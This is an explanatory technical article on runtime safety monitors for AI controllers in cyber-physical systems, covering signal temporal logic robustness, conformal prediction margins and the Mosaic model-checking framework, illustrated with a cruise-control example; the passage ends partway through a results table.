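# Runtime safety monitoring and safety advice for AI controllers in cyber-physical systems

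## AI controllers, safety requirements and runtime advice

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software measures and controls in a closed loop. The process, which engineers call the plant, may be a car, an engine, a chemical reactor or a robot arm. A growing number of these systems use an AI controller, which is a learned policy, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to control actions. Engineers cannot determine how such a network will behave by inspecting its weights, and tests before deployment cover only some of the situations it will meet. A runtime monitor observes the system during operation and assesses whether it is safe or about to become unsafe. It then issues safety advice, which can range from a warning light to an order to hand the system to another controller.

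### Once round the control loop

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed that a driver has set, unless the car ahead gets too close. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) divides such a system into a sampler, an AI controller, a data holder and the plant. The sampler reads the plant at separate moments and adds external inputs, which for cruise control are the speed of the lead car and the gap to it. The AI controller uses this sample to choose an action, here an acceleration. The data holder turns the separate actions into a continuous command, typically by holding each one until the next arrives. The plant, here the car, speeds up or slows down, which changes the gap, and the sampler takes its next reading. The controller gets no new information between readings, and its last action continues to affect the car during that time.

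Conventional controllers have the same role in the control loop as AI controllers. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to predict its behavior over a short period, and picks the action with the best predicted result.

Most AI controllers are trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, engineers run a conventional controller, record what it does in each state, and train a network to reproduce those choices. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained cruise controllers this way in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*. The reward rose as the car approached its set speed and fell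 when the car broke the safe distance. Because one reward combines speed and safety, a policy can score well overall while occasionally breaking the safe distance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, cites a similar result in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated training tasks, where policies trained without a safety constraint scored high returns but violated the safety limits. Trainers can cap the expected amount of violation per run, but single runs can still go badly because the cap applies to an average. This is one reason to monitor each run as it happens.

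### A safety requirement and its margin

A monitor needs a requirement precise enough to compute. Many monitors in this field use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. An STL formula combines numerical comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", and operators such as "always" and "eventually" with a time interval attached. Maler and Ničković describe STL as a real-time logic with numerical conditions added. In their example, a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger fires, the signal must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

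STL also has a quantitative reading called robustness, the signed margin by which a signal meets the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). For a single comparison, the robustness is the distance to the limit. For "always" it is the smallest margin in the interval, for "eventually" the largest, and for two requirements joined by "and" the smaller of their two margins. Xie and colleagues use the requirement that a car's speed should not exceed 60 km/h at any time in 30 seconds. A robustness of −2 means that the car reached 62 km/h.

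A car travelling at 25 m/s is 40 m behind another that keeps a constant 20 m/s, and the gap must stay at or above 20 m. The margin is now 20 m. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so if neither car changes speed, the margin after *t* seconds is 20 − 5*t* metres. It reaches zero after 4 s, and the cars touch after 8 s. The robustness of this predicted motion is +5 m for the requirement "always, over the next 3 s" and −10 m for the same requirement over the next 6 s.

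None of this can be seen from the present margin alone. A car that follows at 20 m/s with the same 40 m gap also has a margin of 20 m, but keeps it indefinitely. A monitor therefore has to predict violations to warn of them rather than just record them, and the quality of its advice depends on the quality of its predictions.

### Safety against performance

Keeping the gap is a safety requirement, while holding the set speed is a performance measure, meaning it measures how well the system does its job. The two conflict if the driver in the example has set 25 m/s. Holding that speed breaks the gap requirement in 4 s, and keeping the gap means driving 5 m/s below the set speed for as long as the slower car stays in front.

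Xie and colleagues measured both for several cruise controllers, each over 100 randomly generated simulation runs. The figures are shares of time steps, and the speed measure compares the car's speed with its target. DDPG and SAC are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Cruise controller | Safe gap kept | Speed measure met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional (model predictive control) | 97% | 65% |
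| Neural network trained by imitation | 51% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, DDPG | 99% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning, SAC | 93% | 94% |

The first two rows show nearly opposite results. The network trained on the output of conventional controllers met the speed measure far more often but lost the safe gap about half the time, so it evidently did not learn their caution. The DDPG controller kept the gap more reliably but met the speed measure less often. The SAC controller does well on both, so the two goals need not conflict, and how much they do depends on the controller and the traffic. This matters for monitoring because almost any intervention that protects the gap will reduce speed somewhat, and a monitor can look excellent on safety by making the system useless, for example by never letting the car move. Song and colleagues guard against this with a separate "liveness" requirement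 that the car must start moving at some point in the run.

### What offline testing leaves open

Offline testing means running the system, usually in simulation, before anyone relies on it. The simplest form samples inputs at random. Falsification instead searches for an input that makes the system violate a requirement. A falsification tool treats the closed loop as a black box. It tries an input signal (for cruise control, a pattern of acceleration by the lead car), computes the robustness of the resulting behavior, and uses the results so far to choose a new input that should lower the robustness. It stops when the robustness turns negative, which means it has found a counterexample, or when it reaches its simulation limit.

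A counterexample proves that a controller has a fault, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the controller is safe. One of Song and colleagues' reinforcement-learned cruise controllers kept the safe distance in all 100 random simulations. One search algorithm then made it fail in 25 of 30 attempts, while two others found no failures. The findings also apply only to the plant and disturbances as the simulator models them.

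Even a thorough search evaluates only the runs it sampled, not the run in progress, with its particular lead driver and wet road. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call what remains after design, testing and formal verification a residual assurance gap. They attribute it to open environments, uncertain perception, incomplete models and distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations met in operation and those in the training data. A runtime monitor addresses this gap by observing the run whose safety is at stake, although it observes only that run and only once it is under way.

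### From observation to advice

Monitoring adds a second chain of steps alongside the control loop: observe, judge, advise and act. The monitor observes sensor readings, and perhaps also the controller's proposed action or signals from inside its network. It computes a measure of danger from these, such as predicted robustness, compares it with a threshold, and issues advice. A person or part of the system must then act on the advice in time.

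An error at any step can affect the later ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned predictive models, distinguishes the error of a stale sensor reading from that of a fresh reading that later software misinterprets. In the car example, a reading half a second old overstates the gap by 2.5 m, so a judgement based on it is off by 2.5 m even if the reasoning is faultless. The survey also warns that detecting an anomaly does not show that the system can recover in time.

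Safety advice takes four forms, which differ in how much they take away from the AI controller.

**An alarm** lets the controller keep choosing and executing its own actions, so it protects the car only if a driver or some other component responds. This arrangement is common. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed practitioners about how their systems handled violations and errors. The question drew 34 respondents, who could give more than one answer. Notifying a human operator was the most common answer, at 30%, followed by handing control to the operator, at 20%.

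**A set of permitted actions** limits the controller's options before it chooses. Braking at a steady 0.625 m/s², starting now, would bring the two cars to the same speed just as the gap reached 20 m. A cautious monitor could therefore permit only braking at that rate or harder, and let the controller choose within that range.

**A corrected action** is given after the controller has made its choice. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that would endanger safety. For example, if the controller proposes to brake at 0.2 m/s², the filter could pass on 0.625 m/s² instead, the nearest value that meets the requirement. It leaves acceptable actions unchanged. The literature often uses "shielding" for both corrected and permitted actions, but *Physical AI* distinguishes between restricting the controller's choice beforehand and correcting it afterwards.

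**A switch** transfers control of the plant, at least temporarily, from the AI controller to a simpler backup controller that engineers trust for safety. This is the Simplex architecture. Zheng and colleagues stress that the backup need not match the AI controller's abilities. A backup that only performs emergency braking or drives at restricted speed may be enough, as long as engineers can verify that it maintains or restores safety from the states in which it takes over.

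A system can combine these forms, using a filter for small local violations and a switch for cases where the monitor's assumptions no longer hold. The later forms protect more directly because they do not wait for anyone to respond, but a wrong judgement then changes what the plant does. In a car, for example, a false alarm that only lights a warning lamp makes the driver glance at the dashboard, while one that triggers the brakes slows the car and may startle the driver behind.

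### False alarms, missed alarms and warning time

A false alarm is an alarm in a run that would have stayed safe without any intervention. A missed alarm is a violation that no alarm preceded. Raising the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. If the monitor in the car example sounds whenever the margin drops below 15 m, it will sound after 1 s, but it will also sound on many ordinary approaches in which the controller was about to brake anyway. With a threshold of 5 m, it will stay quiet on most of those approaches, but it will also stay quiet for the first 3 s of this one and may sound too late if the lead car brakes hard.

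False alarms are harder to count when someone acts on the alarms. If the alarm sounds at 1 s, the driver brakes and the gap never falls below 30 m, the log shows an alarm and no violation, much as it would if the alarm had been unnecessary. *Physical AI* points out that an alarm is not false just because an intervention prevented the failure, and that evaluators need independent evidence of whether a failure would otherwise have occurred.

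How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers, so a high detection rate alone is little evidence that a monitor is worth using. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates the tolerable false-alarm rate for monitors of vision-language-action (VLA) policies, robot controllers that turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into motions. In one of its settings, the monitor caught 88% of failures but had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%. The break-even rate, above which the harm from needless interventions outweighs the benefit of catching failures, was 1.01%. Even for a detector that flagged every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would have been only about 3%.

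Warning time, or lead time, is the interval between the alarm and the violation. The 15 m threshold gives the car 3 s of warning, and the 5 m threshold gives it 1 s. The interval must be long enough for the response. If the car brakes at once, it needs only the gentle 0.625 m/s² computed above. Braking after 3 s requires 2.5 m/s², and braking after 3.8 s, with 1 m of margin left, requires 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. Most scoring schemes would count an alarm at that moment as a correct prediction, but the car would still break the requirement. The monitor's schedule also uses up warning time. Mosaic, which predicts danger with a Markov decision process (a model of states, actions and transition probabilities), runs its check every 5 s of simulated time, so at most one check would fall within the 4 s that the car has.

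Published rates of "early" alarms depend on how early is defined. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which tests another monitor for VLA policies, reports that the monitor raised an early alarm in 48% of the failing runs on one set of simulated robot tasks, against 39% for a version that does not keep learning after deployment. An alarm counted as early if it came before the time the fastest successful run took to finish the same task. The paper notes that this is different from an alarm before the failure becomes unrecoverable. An alarm could count as early even if the robot arm had already knocked a cup off the table.

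## Checking and forecasting compliance with a formal safety requirement

The robustness of an STL requirement is straightforward to compute once a run is over, but during the run part of the signal does not exist yet. For example, a requirement might be that the gap to the car ahead stays at or above 20 m for the next 6 s. After 2 s, a monitor has a third of the data that the formula refers to. It can report only what those data already determine, or it can forecast the remaining 4 s and account for forecast error. In the mid-2010s, researchers worked out how to evaluate unfinished runs exactly, and forecasts with a statistical guarantee followed from 2022.

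### The range of margins still possible

The classic online monitor for STL evaluates a signal whose values are known only up to the present. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) defines its three verdicts as satisfied, violated, and unknown. The verdict is "unknown" during most of an ordinary run, whether a car has 20 m to spare or 1 m.

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces the bare verdict with an interval. Each possible continuation of the signal completes the run and gives it a robustness value, and the interval extends from the lowest of these values to the highest. If the upper end is negative, every continuation violates the requirement, and the monitor reports a violation. If the lower end is positive, every continuation satisfies the requirement, and the monitor reports that the run satisfies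 it. As long as zero lies between the ends, the outcome is undecided.

The monitor can compute both ends of the interval without enumerating continuations. It starts with the numerical comparisons inside the formula. Each comparison has a known margin at moments already sampled, while at future moments its margin can lie anywhere in the range the signal allows. The monitor then works upwards through the formula, applying the usual minimum and maximum rules to the lower and upper ends separately. "Not" reverses the signs and swaps the ends. Each new sample replaces a range with a number, so the interval can shrink but never widen.

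In the running example, the gap starts at 40 m and closes at 5 m/s. Suppose the monitor samples once a second and the gap sensor reads from 0 to 150 m, so any future margin lies between −20 m and +130 m.

| Time | Gap | Margin at that moment | Interval for "always, over 6 s" | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 40 m | 20 m | −20 to 20 m | unknown |
| 1 s | 35 m | 15 m | −20 to 15 m | unknown |
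| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m | −20 to 10 m | unknown |
| 3 s | 25 m | 5 m | −20 to 5 m | unknown |
| 4 s | 20 m | 0 m | −20 to 0 m | unknown |
| 5 s | 15 m | −5 m | −20 to −5 m | violated |

The algorithm of Deshmukh and colleagues keeps a short list of intervals for each part of the formula and updates only the entries that a new sample affects. This is faster than recomputing the whole formula at each sample and takes less memory than storing the whole signal, which would strain the small computers inside vehicles. Some requirements with no time limit need almost no memory. For example, to check that "the margin is always positive", the monitor only needs to store the smallest margin so far.

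They tested the algorithm on simulations, where an early verdict lets the engineer stop a run. One test used a model of a diesel engine's air system, which takes 5 s to simulate 1 s of operation. For one limit on overshoot, the monitor ended 801 of 1,000 runs early and cut the total time from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. For another setting, no run could be stopped early, and the monitor's bookkeeping added about 3 minutes to the 33 hours. On robot programs written by students, early verdicts saved up to 24% of simulation time. The bookkeeping took less than 1% of simulation time for seven of the nine requirements in that test, and roughly 10% for the one that needed the most.

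### Why an "always" requirement needs a forecast

The monitor reports the violation in the table at 5 s, after the car has already broken the requirement. A faster algorithm would not help, because for an "always" requirement the upper end of the interval is the smallest margin seen so far, which turns negative only when a sample is below the limit. The lower end stays at the worst possible value until the window closes, so the monitor can confirm that the requirement is satisfied only at the end. For an "eventually" requirement, the monitor can confirm satisfaction early but can declare a violation only at the deadline. Detecting a violation after it has occurred is useful in simulation, where the failed run can be stopped, but in a moving car it only provides an accurate record of the failure.

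The problem is partly that the continuations include jumps that no car could make, such as a gap that drops from 40 m to zero between two samples. A monitor with a model of the car could discard these and report a violation somewhat earlier, when even full braking could no longer keep the gap above 20 m. But that alarm would still come too late to prevent the violation. To warn while gentle braking is still enough, the monitor has to forecast which continuations are likely.

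Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos had already taken this approach in 2014, with a monitor that uses a predictor to fill in the missing part of the run and then computes the robustness of the completed signal. Deshmukh and colleagues objected a year later that nobody can formally trust such a value while the data are incomplete. The objection is fair, because a forecast robustness of +4 m means little unless we know how far off the forecasts usually are. Answering it requires a record of past forecast errors and a rule for turning them into a margin.

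### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Conformal prediction provides such a rule. It uses past prediction errors to calculate an error margin that holds with a chosen probability, and it works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to STL robustness. The paper's direct method has four steps.

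1. Record runs of the system and divide them into a training set and a calibration set of *n* runs. Use the training set to train a predictor that takes the beginning of a run and forecasts the rest. They used an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences.
2. Cut each calibration run at the moment when the monitor will make its check, and let the predictor complete it. Compute the robustness of the forecast run and subtract the robustness of the real one. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
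3. Choose an acceptable failure probability *a*. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the error margin.
4. During operation, forecast the run, compute its robustness and subtract the margin. Raise an alarm unless the result is above zero.

With 99 calibration runs and *a* = 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the margin. An engineer needs at least 19 calibration runs for 95% confidence, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest recorded error. With 18 runs, the rank is still 19, but there is no 19th error, so the margin is infinite.

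Suppose the predictor forecasts that the AI controller will brake soon and that the smallest gap over the next 6 s will be 24 m, which gives a forecast robustness of +4 m. If the error margin is 3 m, the lower bound on the smallest gap is 21 m and the monitor raises no alarm. If the error margin is 5 m, the bound is 19 m and the monitor raises an alarm. The traffic and the forecast are the same in both cases, and only the predictor's past accuracy differs. The alarm means that the forecast is not good enough to rule out a violation at the chosen confidence, even though no violation is forecast. A poor predictor therefore leads to more false alarms.

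Lindemann and colleagues tried the method on a simulated F-16 fighter performing a maneuver to avoid hitting the ground. The requirement was that the aircraft stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps (2 s). With 5,680 calibration runs and *a* = 5%, the bound held in 96 of 100 new runs, and no run that the monitor had passed violated the requirement. They also monitored two learned lane-keeping controllers on a long left-hand bend in CARLA, a driving simulator, with only 200 calibration runs each. The bound held in 95 of 100 runs for each controller. One run of the controller trained by imitation strayed too far from the center of the lane after the monitor had passed it.

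In the driving test, the monitor used the same LSTM to check two requirements, one on staying near the lane center and one on returning to it promptly after drifting. It could do so because the LSTM forecasts only the car's motion, and the monitor then evaluates the formula on that forecast. Earlier conformal monitors learned to predict the robustness of one particular requirement, so they had to be retrained when the requirement changed.

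A single margin on the whole formula does not show what is likely to go wrong. The indirect method in the same paper puts a margin around the forecast state at each future step and computes the worst robustness that these margins allow, so an operator can see which comparison in the formula is in doubt, and when. This method needs many calibration runs, because all the margins have to hold at once and it divides the allowed failure probability among them. For the F-16, a 5% failure probability over 200 steps leaves 0.025% for each step, and the margins are then infinite with fewer than 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the margin at each step is the largest error in the calibration set. The 200 runs for each car controller were far too few, and the paper used only the direct method there.

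### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that *n* calibration runs and one new run are drawn independently from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − *a*, the real robustness of the new run is no lower than the forecast robustness minus the margin. This probability, which statisticians call marginal coverage, is an average over the draws of both the calibration runs and the new run, so it can be lower than 1 − *a* for a particular set of calibration runs.

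The guarantee is an average over runs and calibration sets, so the probability that the bound holds in the current run may be lower. Suppose that one run in ten takes place in rain, and that the bound holds in 99% of dry runs but only 60% of wet ones. The average is just over 95%, which satisfies a 95% guarantee even though the bound fails in 40% of wet runs. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each calibration set separately, since an unlucky set gives a margin that is too small for every later run. Lindemann and colleagues note that, strictly, each test run requires a new calibration set. They reused one set, which matters little when the set is large.

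The guarantee also limits missed violations, but as a share of all runs rather than of the runs that violate the requirement. When the monitor passes a run that then violates the requirement, the real robustness must have been below the bound, which happens in at most a share *a* of all runs. If a controller violates its requirement in 2% of runs, a monitor with *a* = 5% could miss every violation and still keep its guarantee. An engineer who wants the guarantee to constrain missed violations has to set *a* well below the controller's failure rate. Setting *a* = 0.1% takes at least 999 calibration runs.

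The guarantee does not limit false alarms either. A monitor with an infinite margin satisfies it while raising an alarm on every run. The guarantee also covers only one check at one fixed time, and both experiments made a single check per run. A monitor that repeats the check every second has many chances to be wrong, so it needs a larger margin to keep all the bounds valid together.

Acting on the alarms creates a further difficulty, because the calculation assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Suppose engineers record calibration runs with the AI controller driving alone, then install a backup controller that brakes whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The first alarm is still a valid judgement about what would have happened without the backup, since nothing has changed up to that point. After it, the car brakes hard when the AI controller would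 have kept going, and the recordings may contain few such situations. The predictor still makes forecasts as if the AI controller were in charge. The same problem appears if the AI controller receives the alarm as an input and learns to respond to it.

Recording new calibration runs with the backup installed does not fully solve this. The new runs give a new margin, which changes when the alarms sound and therefore changes the runs again. One option is to freeze the alarm rule that triggers the backup and then measure, on fresh runs of the complete system, how often its bounds hold.

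### When operation differs from calibration

Even without a backup controller, the runs in operation rarely match the calibration runs, which often come from a simulator. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues proposed a margin that allows for this mismatch in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023). Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended the method to groups of vehicles in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025). Both teams assume that the distribution of runs in operation may differ from the calibration distribution by at most a known amount, ε, and make the margin large enough to cover the worst case within that limit.

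They measure the difference with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. In their experiments, they use the total variation distance, which is half the area between the two probability density curves. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the bound ε on this distance is 0.03, an event that happens in 5% of simulated runs can happen in at most 8% of real ones. A bound on the shift in the distribution of whole runs also holds for any number computed from a run, so the same ε applies to the prediction errors.

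An error larger than the margin may be up to ε more likely in operation than in calibration, so the engineer calibrates for a failure probability of *a* − ε instead of *a*. For the total variation distance, the paper's general formula reduces to using the error of rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a* + ε)⌉ as the margin, counting from the smallest. With 99 calibration runs, *a* = 5% and ε = 0.03, that is the 98th smallest error, whereas ordinary conformal prediction uses the 95th. If the 95th smallest error is 3 m and the 98th is 5 m, the car with a forecast gap of 24 m now gets an alarm, which it did not before the correction.

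How much the margin grows therefore depends on how quickly the largest errors increase towards the end of the sorted list. Once ε reaches *a*, the formula selects a position beyond the end of the list, and the margin is infinite however many calibration runs there are. For example, if a monitor tolerates 5% failures, this method cannot give it a finite margin for a shift of 0.05 or more.

Both of the paper's test systems ran in simulation, with *a* = 20%. One was a deliberately simple F-16 example that added random noise to a single altitude recording. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in the test, and ε was 0.142. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test 50 times, each with 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The robust margin reached the intended 80% coverage, but the ordinary margin fell short.

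The other system was a swarm of five drones flying between 14 obstacles. One drone had to reach its goal by step 120 while staying clear of the ground and the obstacles, and the monitor forecast the outcome from step 50. The reference speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. With the robust margin, coverage over the 50 repetitions centered above 80%, but the bounds were lower and more pessimistic. In a further test, the drone also had to keep a communication link to an observer on the ground, directly or through other drones. The ordinary margin again gave too little coverage.

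In the drone example, the speed changed by less than 2%, yet the estimated shift ε was 0.172, which nearly uses up a failure allowance of 20%. With 500 calibration runs, the robust margin is the 487th smallest error instead of the 401st. At 95% confidence, the method would have had no finite margin for this system. The method looks suited to small, well-understood differences between a simulator and a real machine, and much less suited to larger changes, such as a car moving from dry roads to snow.

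Zhao and colleagues estimated ε by comparing prediction errors under both conditions, using 500 runs at the changed speed. They describe the estimate as a way to check the theorem, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But an engineer who had 500 recorded runs from real operation could use them as the calibration set and would not need the robust margin. Without such runs, the designer chooses ε, as is common in control engineering, and the guarantee is only as good as that choice.

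A comparison of three predictors in the same paper shows why a coverage figure says little about how useful a monitor is. With a target of 70%, coverage was 78% for an LSTM, 69% for a convolutional network and 87% for a transformer. The transformer made the worst forecasts. Its errors were so widely spread that the margin became very large, and a large margin is easy to stay within. The resulting bounds bore little relation to the real robustness of individual runs. (The 69% is no cause for concern, as each figure comes from one experiment with 100 test runs.)

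Speed also matters because the monitor's computing time reduces the warning time. The direct method took an average of 0.05 s per run for five drones and 0.09 s for ten, not counting the forecast itself. Zhao and colleagues also improved the indirect method by scoring each calibration run by its largest scaled error over all future moments, so they no longer divide the failure probability among the steps. The version that places margins on the forecast states still took 3.1 s for five drones and 7.8 s for ten, which is too slow for a car that has 4 s before it breaks its safe distance. A version that places margins on the individual comparisons in the formula took 0.19 s or less.

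A different way to handle shift is to reweight the calibration runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to runs that are more common in operation than in the training data. They estimate each weight from how close the run lies to its nearest neighbors in each of the two data sets. If operation involves more wet roads, errors from wet calibration runs count for more. This corrects for the shift that has occurred, whereas Zhao and colleagues guard against the worst shift of a given size. But reweighting needs some recorded runs from operation, the weights are approximate, and no weighting can make up for a kind of run missing from the calibration set. Wang and colleagues use the method to classify complete runs, so a monitor for unfinished runs would also need a forecast.

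### Requirements that change after training

The monitors above read physical quantities such as the gap or the altitude directly. A robot may have only images, and its operators may revise the safety requirement after engineers have trained and calibrated the monitor. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its monitor evaluates requirements about the recent past, such as "the path ahead has been clear for the last 16 steps", and does not forecast. The difficulty is estimating the margins from pixels.

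The designers fix a list of building blocks, each of which applies "always" or "at some point" to one safety quantity over one look-back window. The experiments used seven quantities, such as the clearance in front, and five windows, which makes 70 blocks. A neural network estimates the robustness of all 70 from the images. Operators can then write any requirement that joins blocks with "and" and "or", and the monitor computes the requirement's robustness by taking minima and maxima of the network's outputs. Hoxha and colleagues prove that a less informative set of estimates could not serve the whole family of requirements, provided that the rule for combining the estimates never reverses or amplifies an error.

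One calibration can cover the whole family. For each calibration episode, the engineer takes the largest scaled overestimate among all the blocks, then ranks these numbers as before. Subtracting the resulting margins gives lower bounds that hold simultaneously for all 70 blocks. The minimum or maximum of several lower bounds is a lower bound on the true minimum or maximum, so the guarantee extends to requirements written after calibration. The paper's results use tighter margins, which the monitor recomputes for each requirement from stored errors. This takes no new data, but each margin covers only the requirement it was computed for.

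The paper compares this design with a simpler "rolling" monitor, which estimates only the seven present margins, stores them, and calculates the results for each window itself. This is easier for the network to learn, but one badly wrong estimate makes an "always" result over the last 16 steps wrong, so the error margin has to grow with the window. In a simulated crossroads with three pedestrians, the rolling monitor's error margin was 0.21 for a one-step window, compared with 0.33 for the building-block monitor. For a 16-step window, the error margins were 2.25 and 0.56. The requirement held throughout, but with the 16-step window the rolling monitor certified only 60% of time steps as safe, compared with 87% for the building-block monitor.

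Hoxha and colleagues also tested the monitors on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The monitors received small bird's-eye pictures drawn from the recorded scenes instead of camera footage, so this tests them on real traffic but not on real vision. Coverage stayed above the 90% target for every requirement. One safety-critical requirement held at 96% of time steps. The building-block monitor certified 85% of all steps for it, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. Yet among the steps at which the requirement was broken, it certified 31.9% as safe. The more cautious rolling monitor certified 10.4% of them. This shows the weakness of average coverage on real data, where unsafe moments are so rare that a monitor can get a third of them wrong and barely change its average.

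Those figures come from a guarantee that covers one randomly chosen moment in each episode. The paper also calibrates for a stronger guarantee, in which the bounds hold at every moment of an episode. Under this guarantee, neither monitor certified any unsafe steps, but the building-block monitor certified only 52% of steps for the same requirement. For another requirement, which held 62% of the time, the share it certified fell from 33% to 4%. If every uncertified step triggered an alarm, the alarm would sound almost continuously, including during most of the safe driving.

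## Predicting danger with an abstract model learned from simulation

Conformal monitors forecast how the current run will continue and allow for error in the forecast. Another approach condenses thousands of simulated runs into a small probabilistic model, then uses it to calculate the probability of danger from the current situation. Mosaic, the framework that produced the cruise-control scores given earlier, applied this approach to AI controllers in 2023. Xie and colleagues called it very early work on the safety of such systems, and intended it both to give safety advice while the controller was running and to help with offline testing. *Safety Analysis for AI-enabled Cyber-Physical System*, a companion web page, describes Mosaic as a "lightweight formal analysis technique". Full verification gives definite guarantees but becomes impractical for large systems, whereas Mosaic applies exact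 analysis to a model that only approximates the system.

### Condensing 20,000 runs into a small model

Mosaic's model is a Markov decision process. To build one for a controller, Xie and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs with random inputs and recorded the system's states, the controller's actions and the robustness of the safety requirement. Each state consists of several real numbers whose exact values almost never recur, so Mosaic has to group similar states before it can count how often they occur.

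Mosaic first uses principal component analysis to replace many correlated quantities with three combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. It divides the range of each combination into 10 equal intervals, which gives a grid of 1,000 cells. Each cell that contains recorded states becomes one state of the model. Mosaic also rounds actions to whole numbers. In MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, the source of Mosaic's cruise-control system, the car's acceleration can be any value from −3 to 2 m/s², so rounding leaves at most six actions.

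Transition probabilities come from counting transitions in the runs. If 200 transitions left a cell under the action −1, and 30 of them ended in a particular neighboring cell, the model gives that transition a probability of 15%.

Each cell also gets a safety label based on its worst recorded state, so a single state with too low a robustness makes the whole cell unsafe. Cells on the edge of the safe region can therefore cause needless alarms, and Mosaic has a refinement step to reduce them. Where the robustness values within a cell vary too much, it trains a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of points, to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones. It then rebuilds the model with the new boundary. The finished model had 376 states and 1,983 transitions for the DDPG cruise controller, and 1,507 states and 23,396 transitions for the SAC controller.

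To check the labels, Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs per model and compared the safety of each state with the label of its cell. The two agreed for 86% of states in cruise control and for over 99.9% in the other two systems, an engine's fuel control and a chemical reactor. This check doesn't test the transition probabilities, which every prediction depends on. Also, when nearly all states are safe, even a model that labels every cell safe will score high.

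### The safety query

During operation, Mosaic finds the cell that contains the current state and checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 10 steps is above 80%. If it is, a conventional controller takes over. Otherwise, the AI controller has control. Mosaic repeats this check every 5 s of simulated time.

It gets the answer by probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event in a model exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs. The calculation works backwards from the point where no steps are left, when the probability of danger is 1 for unsafe cells and 0 for all others. With one step left, the probability for a safe cell is the average of its possible next cells' probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities. Repeating this ten times gives the probability of danger within ten steps.

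Suppose the system has a 10% chance of moving from its current cell to an unsafe one at each step, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of danger within 10 steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which is below the 80% threshold, so the AI controller keeps control. The risk per step would have to reach about 15% for the probability to exceed the threshold.

The answer also depends on which actions the controller chooses. By the usual convention for a query of this form, the probability of danger has to exceed 80% for every possible choice of actions. Mosaic would then hand over control only when danger is likely even with the safest actions that the AI controller took from those cells in simulation, so it could fail to step in when the controller is about to choose a more dangerous action.

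The query also covers only a short time ahead. The MathWorks model has a control step of 0.1 s. If Mosaic uses the same step, the query's 10 steps cover 1 s, and a monitor that runs it every 5 s leaves the other 4 s unchecked. In the running example, the car breaks its safe distance after 4 s, so a check at 0 s would miss this and the next check, at 5 s, would come too late.

A coarse grid makes the predicted timing even less precise. Suppose one of the three axes were the gap to the car ahead, from 0 to 150 m, in intervals of 15 m. A car closing at 5 m/s takes 3 s, or 30 steps, to cross one interval. In the counts, about one step in 30 leads to the next cell, so the model's estimate of the chance that the car leaves its cell within 10 steps is 29%, wherever in the cell it is. In reality, a car 2 m from the boundary is certain to cross it in that time, and a car 10 m away cannot. Since 29%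 is far below the threshold, the alarm would sound only after the car had entered a cell with an unsafe label. The worst-case labels partly make up for this, because a cell that straddles the safety limit counts as unsafe throughout and so gives some early warning. Refinement splits such cells, which makes the labels more accurate but reduces that warning.

### Results for nine controllers

Xie and colleagues tested each of nine AI controllers alone and with Mosaic, using 100 random simulated runs for each setup. The figures are shares of time steps. TD3 is another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the networks were trained by imitation.

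| System and AI controller | Safety, AI alone | Safety, with Mosaic | Performance, AI alone | Performance, with Mosaic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 98.8% | 98.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% |
| Cruise control, SAC | 93.0% | 95.6% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 85.4% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
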